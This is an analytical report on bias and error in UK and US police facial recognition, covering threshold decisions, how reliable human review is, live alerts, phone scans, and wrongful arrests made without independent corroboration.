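Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the test. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The NPCC reversed the order the following month after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. At today's rate of about 25,000 searches a month, 3,500 searches would produce a possible match instead of 14,000.

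The forces argued on operational grounds. NPCC documents record their complaint that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". A search that returns nobody can leave a rape or burglary unsolved. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, responded by asking whether the technology is only useful if its users accept racial and gender bias. He also pointed out that wrong matches waste police time.

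The two percentages do not measure how many correct leads the forces lost. The Home Office and the NPCC would not disclose the thresholds. If the higher one was no stricter than 0.90 and the laboratory's rates applied, the software would have found at least 92% of the people who were in the database. Since 14% of searches produced leads at that threshold, the right person would have been in the database in at most 15% of searches. At the lower threshold, another 41% of searches would have returned only strangers, and these would make up nearly three-quarters of the searches with leads. But blurred street footage may have pushed many correct matches below the higher threshold, in which case the forces did lose many suspects. To find out which happened, the NPCC would have had to count the correct leads at each threshold.

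According to the same documents, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025. That is weak evidence that reviewers were catching errors, since nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. The arrest of Alvi Choudhury became public a few months later. Wilding and Booth write in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. His case shows that human review can fail, but a single case can't show whether it fails more often for one demographic group.

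Few people outside the police and the Home Office could question the decision at the time. Ministers knew of the bias from October 2024, according to an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of it only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

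The Home Office has bought a replacement for the existing software from the supplier Idemia. It first planned an operational test for early 2026, and in November 2026 it said that forces could begin to adopt the new software "from next year". It described the new software as "without bias". An earlier Home Office *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test claims only that, at some settings, the software is highly accurate and the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The Home Office had not yet chosen the operating settings, and police may ask to change them once the system is running. A force short of leads could therefore press for a lower threshold again. According to Bot Mutiny, inspectors found in November 2026 that the existing software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

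### The other-race effect

People tend to be worse at recognising faces from ethnic groups other than their own, which psychologists call the other-race effect. The usual explanation is that they have had less practice at telling such faces apart. *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined results from 39 research articles, covering almost 5,000 participants. People were 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face they had seen before if it was of their own race, and 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen if it was of another race.

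Those were memory tests, whereas a police reviewer can look at both pictures together. In *The other-race effect does not rely on memory* (Megreya, White and Burton, 2011), British and Egyptian participants compared faces shown at the same time and still did worse with faces of the other race. However, people who were good at matching faces of their own race also tended to be good with the other. Selecting accurate reviewers should therefore reduce errors for everyone, even if a gap remains. Bate and colleagues found in *The limits of super recognition* (2019) that super-recognisers also show the other-race effect.

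Average accuracy can hide differences in how well people match faces from different demographic groups. A University of Reading research blog defends police software by citing human error rates as high as 32.5% and 34% on two standard face-matching tests. These averages give fair reason to doubt that people outperform software overall, but they don't show how errors vary by group. A facial examiner's feature-by-feature method might reduce these differences by directing attention to details that an untrained viewer would overlook. A police laboratory could check this by testing its examiners on faces from each group and reporting the results separately.

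Reviewers may also rely more on the software's answer when they compare faces of another race. In Barragan and colleagues' experiments, volunteers relied more on the software's label when masks made the faces harder to compare. If unfamiliarity with faces of another race has the same effect, reviewers will defer to the software most when their own judgement is weakest.

### When a check narrows or widens the gap

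The number of innocent people whom police wrongly identify depends on three things:

wrong identifications = searches for people who are not in the database × false positive rate × share of false positives that reviewers accept

Reviewers affect only the share of false positives that are accepted as identifications. If they accept the same share for every group, they reduce the number of wrong identifications but leave the ratio between groups unchanged.

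Suppose police run 10,000 searches each for White and Black people who are not in the database, using the laboratory's 0.80 threshold. The software returns a stranger in 4 of the searches for White people and 550 of those for Black people. Assume that a reviewer accepts 21% of false positives, as Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers did with the hardest pairs, and that the other-race effect multiplies this by 1.56, to about 33%.

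| Who checks | Wrong identifications, White | Wrong identifications, Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 550 | 138 |
| One reviewer, equally accurate with both groups | 0.8 | 116 | 138 |
| One White reviewer | 0.8 | 180 | 215 |
| Two White reviewers who must both accept | 0.2 | 59 | 335 |
| One White and one Black reviewer who must both accept | 0.3 | 38 | 138 |

A White reviewer in this example prevents 370 wrong identifications of Black people but widens the ratio between the groups. Adding a second White reviewer prevents another 121 and widens the ratio further, because both reviewers are less used to Black faces. A mixed pair gives each group one reviewer who is used to faces like theirs. This cancels the difference the reviewers would add and produces the fewest wrong identifications of Black people, but the software's own difference remains.

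The table is only an illustration. The 1.56 comes from memory tests, and the example assumes that the other-race effect is equally strong in both directions and that reviewers' errors are unrelated. The White rate of 0.04% it starts from is uncertain, but the direction of each change does not depend on that rate.

Reviewers would narrow the ratio if they rejected a larger share of the false positives in the group that the software misidentifies more often. This is plausible if the software gives a high similarity score to two Black women whom most people could easily tell apart. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers accepted just 8.5% of the false positives that passed only the laxest threshold, so some of the software's mistakes are much easier for people to spot than others.

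To close the gap completely, a reviewer who accepted 21% of the false positives for White people could accept only about 0.15% of those for Black people. Even the specialist examiners in the 2018 test gave their strongest "same person" rating to 0.9% of the pairs that showed different people, and most police reviewers aren't examiners. If a difference in the software is close to this large, changing the threshold or the software will reduce it far more than asking reviewers to be careful.

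### Unequal exposure

Even if the software and the human reviewers were equally accurate for every demographic group, one group could still suffer more wrong identifications than another if police searched for, photographed or scanned its members more often.

In Britain this starts with arrests, which supply most of the photographs. Black people make up 4% of the population of England and Wales, but about 10% of arrests in the figures the National Physical Laboratory used. To see how the mix of suspects affects who appears in search results, the laboratory recalculated its results as if its probe images had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as arrests. The table compares each group's share of those arrests with its share of the strangers the software ranked first, at a threshold of 0.70.

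| Group | Share of arrests | Share of strangers ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Uneven error rates largely explain why Asian men account for 7% of the arrests but 27% of the false top matches. The mix of suspects also matters, because when the laboratory gave every group an equal number of searches, Black women's share of false top matches rose from 9% to 37% and White men's fell from 29% to 4%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of probe images can affect fairness more than bias in the software does. Its reference database was still evenly balanced, so these figures are not estimates of who appears in real search results.

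With phone scans, people create the unequal exposure before the software runs, because an officer decides whom to photograph. Even a perfect reading of the phone's results does not correct this imbalance. Bot Mutiny reports that ethnic minority people accounted for 24% of South Wales Police's scans in 2025, compared with 7% of the local population and 11% of arrests. The force made only 271 scans that year, so a few busy officers could have influenced the figures. The force said the figures raised "concerns about disproportionality" and that it was reviewing its approach.

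With live recognition, police also choose who goes on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. If they park a van where many Black people live, more Black people will pass the cameras, and even an unbiased system will produce more false alerts about them. A watchlist with more young Black men on it also contains more potential lookalikes for a young Black man who walks past, which can raise his chance of a false alert. To separate these effects from bias in the software, a force has to record the demographics of both the watchlist and the people who pass the cameras. According to its *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), Essex Police does not routinely collect demographic data on its watchlists, because it chooses people based on crime data and intelligence.

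### False alerts in London and the Essex pause

Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false live alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people, according to the force's annual report on live facial recognition. Chance is an unlikely explanation, despite the small number of alerts. Even if 40% of the people passing the cameras had been Black, eight or more of ten false alerts would have involved Black people only about 1% of the time. The imbalance could come from the watchlists, the software or both.

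British forces have tested their live software for bias more thoroughly since the 2020 Bridges ruling against South Wales Police. In Essex, the tests led to disagreement about what the results meant. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past the force's cameras in Chelmsford in February 2025. The system recognised about half of those on the watchlist. Among people who should have triggered an alert, the recognition rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black people than for White people, according to the force's own review, *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026).

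A White offender was therefore more likely to walk past unnoticed. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that the difference "warrants further investigation". The officers beside the van could not correct it either.

The National Physical Laboratory then ran the same supplier's software on footage from five police operations in 2022, in which volunteers from the same Metropolitan Police dataset had walked through real crowds. At the force's threshold of 55, the software recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of White men (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, 2026). The difference was not statistically significant, so the laboratory classed the software as equitable at that setting. At a threshold of 50, false alerts differed significantly between groups. This study also excluded correction by operators.

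Both tests found that the software recognised Black men most often, by a similar margin, though only one found a statistically significant difference. In a test with a few hundred people, a real difference of eight percentage points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Lighting and location made slightly more difference than ethnicity, with recognition rates ranging from 84% in one operation to 93% in another.

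There is less evidence on false alerts. Four of the six false positives in the Cambridge test involved Black people, who accounted for 23.8% of the observations. The researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this but called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive", as quoted in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. Chance would produce an imbalance this large about 3% of the time if every observation were independent, but the actors walked past repeatedly, so this figure is less reliable. Essex Police nevertheless states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications.

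The force stopped using live recognition on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. Jennings traces one to a tiny watchlist picture that the system should have rejected. Another scored 55.19, barely above the threshold. The third involved a side view of a missing child and scored 75.46. Officers stopped the wrong person in at least two of these cases. When the force later compared the pictures by eye, it found that both pairs looked alike.

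Essex Police's published explanation attributes the pause to the Cambridge results, whereas Jennings also cites the false alerts. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from the ICO. The force had run a small trial with its own officers in July 2024 and obtained American test results from the supplier, so the campaign group Big Brother Watch overstated the case when it accused the force of deploying a system it "had not even tested". But the force had scanned millions of faces before it had the results of an independent test in British street conditions.

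During the pause, the supplier changed the software to reduce the difference in recognition rates, and the force raised the minimum sizes for faces on the watchlist and on camera. The force kept the threshold at 55. The police chief scientific adviser had warned that a higher threshold would miss dangerous offenders, and that lowering it to 51 would find only 1.7% more people and cause more false alerts.

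Essex Police resumed live facial recognition in April 2026. In the next 22 deployments, the system scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, none of them false, according to the supplier's figures in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Before the pause, the force had recorded four false alerts in about 2.6 million faces. At that rate, scanning 353,000 faces would produce no false alerts more than half the time, so this result doesn't yet show that the changes worked.

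## What officers do after a live alert or a phone scan

When a live camera matches a passer-by to a watchlist, officers have to judge the match while the person is walking away. If they approach, they can learn things that a reviewer at a desk cannot, such as the person's height and the name they give. Officers on the street therefore have the best chance of catching a false match, but they usually have to stop an innocent person to do it.

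### From the alert to the conversation

High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe the Metropolitan Police's current procedure, which dates from September 2024, in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. The cameras cover a "zone of recognition", the area in which they can get reliable pictures of faces. A trained operator watches the video to make sure the system is working and to support the officers on the street. The system blurs every face that has not triggered an alert, so the operator can't scan the crowd for people who look suspicious.

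When a similarity score passes the match threshold, specially trained "engagement officers" compare the camera still with the watchlist photograph. They have to consider whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings could have caused a false alert, such as a close family resemblance, a poor watchlist picture or bad light. If they think the match is plausible, they decide whether to approach. An alert must not lead automatically to a stop, but the policy's "general expectation" is that officers will speak to the person.

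Officers then try to establish who the person is, usually by asking for a name and checking it against police records. Under the policy, an alert alone does not justify an arrest, a search or detention. But if the person does not comply, and officers honestly believe they must arrest or detain that person before they can make further checks, they may do so. They must then complete the checks as soon as they reasonably can.

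A correct alert does not always lead to an arrest. Watchlists can include missing people, victims of serious crime and people under court orders, and officers may only need to check that someone is safe or obeying an order.

### What an officer can see that the camera cannot

A watchlist photograph shows a face and may be years old. An officer facing someone can also see their height, build and approximate age, and can look for a tattoo or scar that police recorded at an earlier arrest. Some of these details can rule a person out immediately, even if the faces look very similar.

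Identity documents are useful mainly because officers can check the name and date of birth on them. The photograph helps less, since people often fail to notice that an ID shows someone other than the person carrying it. A wanted person may also carry a relative's documents.

The person's explanation is useful if officers can verify it. They may quickly find support in police records for a claim such as "you're looking for my brother". Officers learn little from a simple denial, because a wanted person would also deny being the person they are looking for.

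Behaviour is a weaker clue, because someone who turns away may be avoiding arrest or may just dislike the cameras. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* describes how officers at a 2019 trial in Romford stopped two people who had covered their faces near the camera van because they didn't want the police to process their biometric data. The system had not produced an alert for either of them.

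### The London trials of 2018–19

The most detailed independent record of how officers treat alerts comes from early trials with much less accurate software. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six of the force's ten trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*. These six took place between June 2018 and February 2019 (The Register, 2019).

The software produced 42 matches that the researchers could assess. Officers compared the pictures and rejected 16 matches. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the software had matched eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

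The Metropolitan Police commissioned the study but attacked its findings, according to Tony Thompson (2019) in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. Eight of the 42 matches proved correct, which gives the headline error rate of 81%. That rate counts the matches for four people whom officers lost as errors, although nobody knows who those people were. Without those matches, the rate is 79%, assuming that officers were right about the 16 matches they rejected.

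On the same assumption, officers rejected 16 of the 30 false alerts and stopped the wrong person in the other 14. Their review raised the share of correct matches from 21% to 36%. Fussey and Murray saw a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to act on the software's alerts.

Officers rejected more than a third of the software's matches, so they were not simply obeying it. But they acted on 47% of the false alerts, while untrained volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment accepted only 21% of the hardest false positives. The officers had neither the clear pictures nor the unlimited time that the volunteers had. An officer may also approach someone while still in doubt, because a short conversation seems the easiest way to resolve it.

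### Live results since 2024

Live alerts are now much more accurate. In July 2024, the Metropolitan Police raised its match threshold from 0.60 to 0.62, and then to 0.64. Between January and 10 September that year, 2.1% of its alerts were false, or one for every 33,435 faces that passed the cameras. In the rest of 2024, it had 453 alerts and none was false. At the earlier rate, nine or ten would have been false, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The higher threshold probably helped, but the force also changed its policy that September.

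Fewer than half of the force's correct alerts in 2024–25 led to an arrest (962 of 2,067, according to POST). Results also depend on whom police are looking for and where. Carter (2026) reports in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* that the British Transport Police scanned more than half a million faces in a London trial, with one false positive and no arrests. The Metropolitan Police made 173 arrests in Croydon, where slightly fewer people passed its cameras.

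The court judgment also gives a rare figure for what officers do when an alert is wrong. The Metropolitan Police had 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025, and officers had contact with the person in eight of them, or two-thirds. The proportion was just under half in the early trials, but the numbers are too small to show that officers have become worse at rejecting false alerts. In the four cases without contact, officers may sometimes have lost the person in the crowd rather than rejected the match.

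Officers may find today's false alerts harder to reject. Under a stricter match threshold, the people wrongly flagged look more like the person being sought, and an officer who has seen only correct alerts may check the next one less carefully. An officer's doubts about a face also carry less weight when the software is so often right.

Suppose an officer is as accurate as Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers were with the hardest pairs, answering "different" for 33% of true matches and 79% of false ones. An answer of "different" then multiplies the odds that the alert is right by 0.33 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.42. With 2,067 correct alerts and ten false ones, the odds fall from about 207:1 to 86:1, so the alert is still about 99% likely to be right.

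Suppose the person's height clearly disagrees with the police record in one in 500 correct alerts, because of mistakes in the records, and in half of false alerts. Finding such a mismatch then multiplies the odds that the alert is right by 0.004. The table shows how likely an alert is to be right after each discovery.

| What the officer knows | 2018–19 trials | Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
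| Only that there was an alert | 21% | 99.5% |
| The faces look different to the officer | 10% | 98.9% |
| The height is clearly wrong | 0.1% | 45% |

The figures for height are invented, and real officers may judge faces better or worse than the volunteers did. But the example shows why a second look at the same two pictures offers little protection when false alerts are rare. An officer who rejected every match that looked doubtful would mostly let wanted people go. Officers need information that doesn't come from the face to find the few people the system has wrongly matched.

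### Who forms the suspicion

Without facial recognition, an officer who stops a wanted person has usually recognised them or noticed that they fit a description. Using data from the two major British police trials of live recognition, the sociologists Fussey, Davies and Innes argued in *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* (2021) that an alert changes this. In their account, the software makes the first identification, and officers become "intermediaries" who interpret its suggestion and act on it. The alert also primes officers to think that the person may be wanted before they approach them.

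Fussey and colleagues trace some of this suspicion to the watchlist. Police add people to it because they belong to a general category, such as people with a certain kind of police record. Sociologists call this "bureaucratic suspicion". Many of the photographs come from earlier arrests, so the system directs officers' attention towards people the police already know.

The Metropolitan Police's watchlists in 2023 and 2024 held about 10,000 to 17,000 names, far more than an officer could memorise. An officer who receives an alert will therefore rarely have any suspicion of their own to compare it with.

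The police reply that officers remain free not to act. The Metropolitan Police's policy requires officers to assess each alert, and those in the early trials rejected many. Fussey and colleagues partly agree, arguing that police discretion affects how the technology works as well as being affected by it. People also decide who goes on the watchlist and where the cameras go.

However, officers are less free to let someone pass than to stop them. Under the policy, they are generally expected to speak to the person. An officer who ignores a correct alert may also have to explain why a wanted person got away, while an officer who stops the wrong person can cite the alert.

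Counting how often officers agree with the software cannot settle the dispute. If 99.5% of alerts are correct, careful and careless officers will both agree with almost all of them. In evidence to a parliamentary committee in 2021, Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens called for police to monitor how often and in what circumstances officers decide against the software's advice. These records would be useful only if they also showed whether the officer or the software was right. A force could also put volunteers' lookalikes on a test watchlist and count how many of the resulting false alerts officers rejected.

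### The Shaun Thompson case

On 23 February 2024, live cameras near London Bridge station matched Shaun Thompson to a photograph of his brother, and officers stopped him. Thompson is a Black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that works with young people in areas affected by violence. A court had issued a warrant for his brother's arrest for breach of bail, after the brother was accused of causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

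The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, according to Holgate and Farbey, but they still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to let them take his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after looking at a picture of his passport on his phone and police records about his brother. Computer Weekly reports that the stop lasted almost 30 minutes.

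Thompson later said that officers had threatened him with arrest although both he and they knew the software was wrong. His statement appears in Big Brother Watch's *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*.

The software had found a face that closely resembled the one on its list, and comparing the two brothers' faces again could not have settled whether Thompson was the wanted man. The records and the passport settled it, and the officers made no arrest, so in one sense the human check worked. But the officers' doubts did not end the stop, and Thompson had to prove that he was not the man they wanted.

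The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argue that an alert does not by itself give police reasonable suspicion, because it may be wrong. They conclude that a person has no duty to answer questions just because of an alert. Under the force's current policy, an alert alone is also not enough to justify detention. But an officer could see someone who lawfully refuses to answer as "non-compliant", and the policy allows officers to arrest a non-compliant person before finishing their checks. An innocent person may therefore have to choose between risking arrest and giving information they have no duty to provide.

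Three weeks after the stop, the Metropolitan Police decided to review its policy. In May 2024, Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, began a legal challenge. The force published a new policy in September and agreed in December to pay Thompson a settlement. He and Carlo withdrew their claims about the old policy, including his claim about the stop, and then challenged the new one.

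The claimants argued that the new policy left police too free to choose where to put the cameras. The court had to decide whether the policy's limits depended in practice on the law or on the "will of those who apply it". It unanimously dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, found that the policy's rules on the purpose of an operation, the people on the watchlist and the location worked together to prevent arbitrary decisions. A senior officer must also decide that each operation is proportionate.

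One of the disputed rules allows police to use cameras in a "crime hotspot", an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local policing area. Officers can rely partly on "operational experience" to identify hotspots, and the claimants said this phrase was too vague. The judges said it meant the force's collective knowledge of policing London, not an individual officer's hunch. They contrasted the policy with the 2020 Bridges case, in which South Wales Police had no clear rules on who could go on a watchlist or where it could use cameras.

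The court did not decide whether the officers had treated Thompson properly, because he had settled his claim about the stop. The claimants also did not argue that the new policy was disproportionate. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) considers the questions this narrow challenge left unanswered. Thompson announced an appeal on the day of the judgment, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. The High Court's decision appears to be the latest ruling in the case.

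### Phone scans

In a phone scan, the officer chooses the person before using the software. The officer may already suspect them of an offence or of giving a false name, so the software can reinforce that suspicion.

Suppose an officer doesn't believe a woman who has given her real name, and scans her face. The app returns a photograph of a wanted woman who looks like her. She says it isn't her, but a wanted woman would say the same. Unless the officer checks something else, such as her height or a tattoo, the false match will make her truthful answer look like a lie. If the search finds nobody, the officer may wrongly conclude that she lied about her name, when the police may never have photographed her.

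A phone scan can also search many more photographs than a live camera, which makes a false match more likely. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test of the Metropolitan Police's live software, at a threshold of 0.6, increasing the watchlist from 1,000 people to 10,000 raised the rate of false matches from one face in 60,000 to one in 6,000. But an officer using a phone can take a clear picture from the front, retake it if it is blurred, and compare the result with the person standing there.

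More British forces are adopting phone scans. South Wales and Gwent already use them, and Merseyside Police installed the technology on 125 officers' phones in a pilot area in November 2025, Liberty Investigates reports. The Metropolitan Police has begun a six-month trial with 100 officers, according to Privacy International (2026). Thames Valley and West Yorkshire have explored scanning faces through Motorola's Pronto app, which the company says more than half of UK forces already use for other police work.

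The Home Office says it has no plans for a national rollout, but it has discussed one with police forces several times and is developing a national face-matching service that could support phone scans. Murray objects that forces are expanding their use of the technology before Parliament has dealt with its effects on human rights.

Merseyside Police says its officers scan someone only after they have exhausted other reasonable ways to identify them. This rule could reduce errors as well as unnecessary scans, because an officer who has already asked questions and looked at documents has something to compare the match with. A West Midlands officer told the force's ethics committee that scanning someone at a protest would require a "policing purpose and a reasonable belief that the group will cause disruption". This standard is looser, because police could scan someone because of the group they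 were with, without suspecting them individually.

In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gives its officers a phone app called Mobile Fortify. In 2025, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' homeland security committee told the news site 404 Media that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status, and had said an officer could disregard even a birth certificate showing American citizenship. This is a political opponent's summary of what officials said, not a written rule. An officer who followed it would ignore independent evidence that could expose a false match.

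## Corroborating a match before an arrest

On the street, an officer can test a match by talking to the person. A detective with a retrospective match has usually never met the candidate, but has more time and can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the candidate's face. In most of the known wrongful arrests, basic checks for such evidence would probably have cleared the person.

### Evidence that can expose a wrong match

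A finding supports a match if it is more likely when the match is right than when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio that facial examiners use can also measure corroboration:

strength of corroboration = probability of the finding if the candidate is the culprit ÷ probability of the finding if the candidate is a lookalike

One independent check can greatly change the probability that a lead is right. Suppose, using invented percentages, that half of a force's leads are right, and that phone records would show 90% of culprits' phones near the scene at the time of the crime but only 2% of lookalikes' phones. If the records show a candidate's phone near the scene, the odds that the lead is right are multiplied by 45, and the probability rises from 50% to 98%. If they show the phone elsewhere, the probability falls to about 9%. In the earlier example of human review, a reviewer's answer of "same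 person" multiplied the odds by only about three.

Many facts in a case file are about as likely to be true of a wrong match as of a correct one. The software tends to return people of the same sex, ethnicity and rough age as the person in the probe image, so fitting the description "white man in his thirties" adds little support. A criminal record is also weak support, because nearly everyone in a custody database has been in trouble with the police. A conviction for an unusual and very similar crime is stronger support, as long as the reviewer who accepted the match didn't know about it.

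| Check | Where police can look | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Phone records, card payments, number-plate cameras | Someone else may have had the phone, card or car |
| Alibi | The person's own account, work rotas, hospital or prison records | Memories fade, and friends may lie |
| Physical description | Height and tattoos in custody records, a recent photograph, a visit | Witnesses misjudge height and age |
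| Link to the crime | Fingerprints, DNA, stolen goods | The culprit may have left none |
| Witnesses | A description recorded before the search, or someone who knows the culprit | Descriptions are often vague |

A witness's evidence is independent only if the witness has not seen the match. An officer who holds up the candidate's photograph and asks "Is this him?" suggests the answer. A better approach is to show the original footage to people who might know the culprit and ask who it is, without suggesting a name.

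A candidate's address can also cast doubt on a match. Burglars and thieves often offend fairly close to home, while a national database contains lookalikes from all over the country. If two candidates look equally like the person in the picture, and one lives nearby while the other lives a hundred miles away, the distant one is usually less likely to be the culprit. Some offenders travel, so distance can't rule anyone out, but it is a good reason to look for evidence that the candidate made the journey.

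Police have reasons not to make every check. A visit can prompt a guilty person to flee or destroy evidence, and someone dangerous may hurt another victim while detectives wait for records. Obtaining phone records also invades the candidate's privacy, especially when the candidate may have no connection to the case. Detectives can start with information the police already hold, such as a recorded height or a prison release date, and request private records only if the candidate still fits. For a minor theft in England and Wales, they can also invite the person to a voluntary interview.

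### Why a line-up does not test a match

In a photo line-up, a witness looks at a picture of the suspect among pictures of "fillers", people police know to be innocent of the crime. If the suspect is also innocent and the line-up is fair, the witness has no more reason to pick the suspect than to pick any of the fillers. With five fillers, about one in six mistaken picks will be of the suspect.

This protection weakens when a facial recognition search produced the suspect. Police usually choose fillers who fit a general description, but the software has searched thousands or millions of faces for one that looks like the culprit's. A witness who remembers the culprit may pick the lookalike because of the same resemblance.

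Suppose witnesses pick the culprit in half of the six-person line-ups that include him, and pick somebody in 40% of those that don't. They will pick an innocent suspect 6.7% of the time if he looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by 7.5. If an innocent suspect looks so much like the culprit that witnesses are three times as likely to pick him as any one filler, they will pick him 15% of the time, and a pick multiplies the odds by only 3.3. If half of the leads that reach a line-up are right, the probability of guilt after a pick is then 77%, rather than the 88% a detective would calculate by treating the line-up as an ordinary one.

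Choosing fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does would restore the equal chances, but it would also make it harder for the witness to pick out a guilty suspect. A panel of psychologists led by Gary Wells recommended in 2020 that police have evidence against a suspect before holding a line-up. A line-up can also affect the trial, because a witness who later recognises the suspect in court may be remembering the photograph rather than the crime.

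The NYPD arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 after the woman who had reported the crime picked him from a photo line-up, even though he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described. Police in England and Wales normally hold a formal identification procedure only once they have grounds to arrest someone, so they can't use it to supply those grounds.

### Arrests that followed a line-up

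In October 2018, a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The following March, an examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a facial recognition search using a still from the shop's security video and selected an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. The examiner's report carried a warning in capital letters that the result was not a positive identification or grounds for arrest.

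A Detroit detective then showed a six-person line-up that included Williams's photograph to a woman who worked for the shop's security contractor. She picked him, but she had only watched the video and had not seen the theft itself. Her choice was therefore a third comparison with the same footage, after those by the software and the examiner.

Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. During the interview, he held the still next to his face to show that he was not the man in it. Williams had been driving home from work when the thief was in the shop, and he had posted a video of himself singing along to a song in the car. Police could have cleared him by asking where he was that evening, though after more than a year he might not have remembered without the video. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, blamed sloppy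 investigative work.

Three years later, the same police force arrested Porcha Woodruff for a robbery and carjacking. A woman had returned the victim's phone to a petrol station, and a detective requested a facial recognition search using a still of her from the station's video. The software matched the still to a 2015 police photograph of Woodruff, although a more recent driving-licence photograph was available. The victim picked the 2015 photograph out of a line-up.

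Officers came to Woodruff's home on 16 February 2023, 18 days after the robbery, when she was eight months pregnant. The victim had said nothing about the woman involved in the robbery being pregnant, so a visit to Woodruff before applying for the arrest warrant would have shown police the discrepancy. Police held her for about 11 hours, and prosecutors dropped the case the next month. James White, who had succeeded Craig as police chief, also blamed poor investigative work rather than the technology. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams barred its police from holding a line-up based on a facial match alone.

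Christopher Gatlin's case shows that a line-up can introduce a new error. The facial recognition search used a poor picture of a man who had attacked a security guard on a railway platform near St Louis. Detectives then showed a line-up to the guard, even though he had a brain injury and had told police that he couldn't remember the attackers. Their body-camera recording shows that he first chose other men, and that a detective kept prompting him until he chose Gatlin. A judge later threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges, but Gatlin had already spent 17 months in jail.

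Gatlin had no apparent connection with the station. Officers had months to request phone records that could have shown whether he was there that evening. They could also have concluded that a witness who did not remember the attackers could not identify anyone.

A facial recognition search by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida led to the arrest of Robert Dillon in August 2024, after a man tried to lure a child away from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. Police described the software's similarity score for Dillon's photograph as a 93% match, and two witnesses then picked him from a line-up. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, near Fort Myers. Evidence of whether he was in Jacksonville Beach on the day of the incident would have been a much better test than a line-up. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

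Dillon was not the only innocent person caught up in such a case in Jacksonville. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes the case of a 38-year-old man she calls Nick. The case cost him $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report that should have been removed survived. An arrest can therefore keep doing harm after police accept that they had the wrong man. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, concludes that officers there treated search candidates as probable cause for an arrest, when they should have investigated them independently.

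### Arrests that relied on an officer's comparison

In other cases, officers compared the faces themselves instead of holding a line-up. In spring 2025, a woman with a false military identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Facial recognition software used by a neighbouring police force returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman in Tennessee, as a possible match. A Fargo detective looked at her driving licence and social media pictures, and wrote that her face, build and hair appeared to match the suspect's.

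US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, and Fargo police did not interview her until December. Her lawyer obtained bank records showing that she was spending money in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away, at the time of the frauds. She left jail on Christmas Eve, after more than five months in custody.

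The detective looked for more evidence, but all of it came from pictures of Lipps. Build and hair can lend some support to a facial match, but many women share them. The bank records were independent of her appearance, and police could have requested them before asking for a warrant. Fargo's police chief later acknowledged errors, including the department's reliance on the neighbouring force's result.

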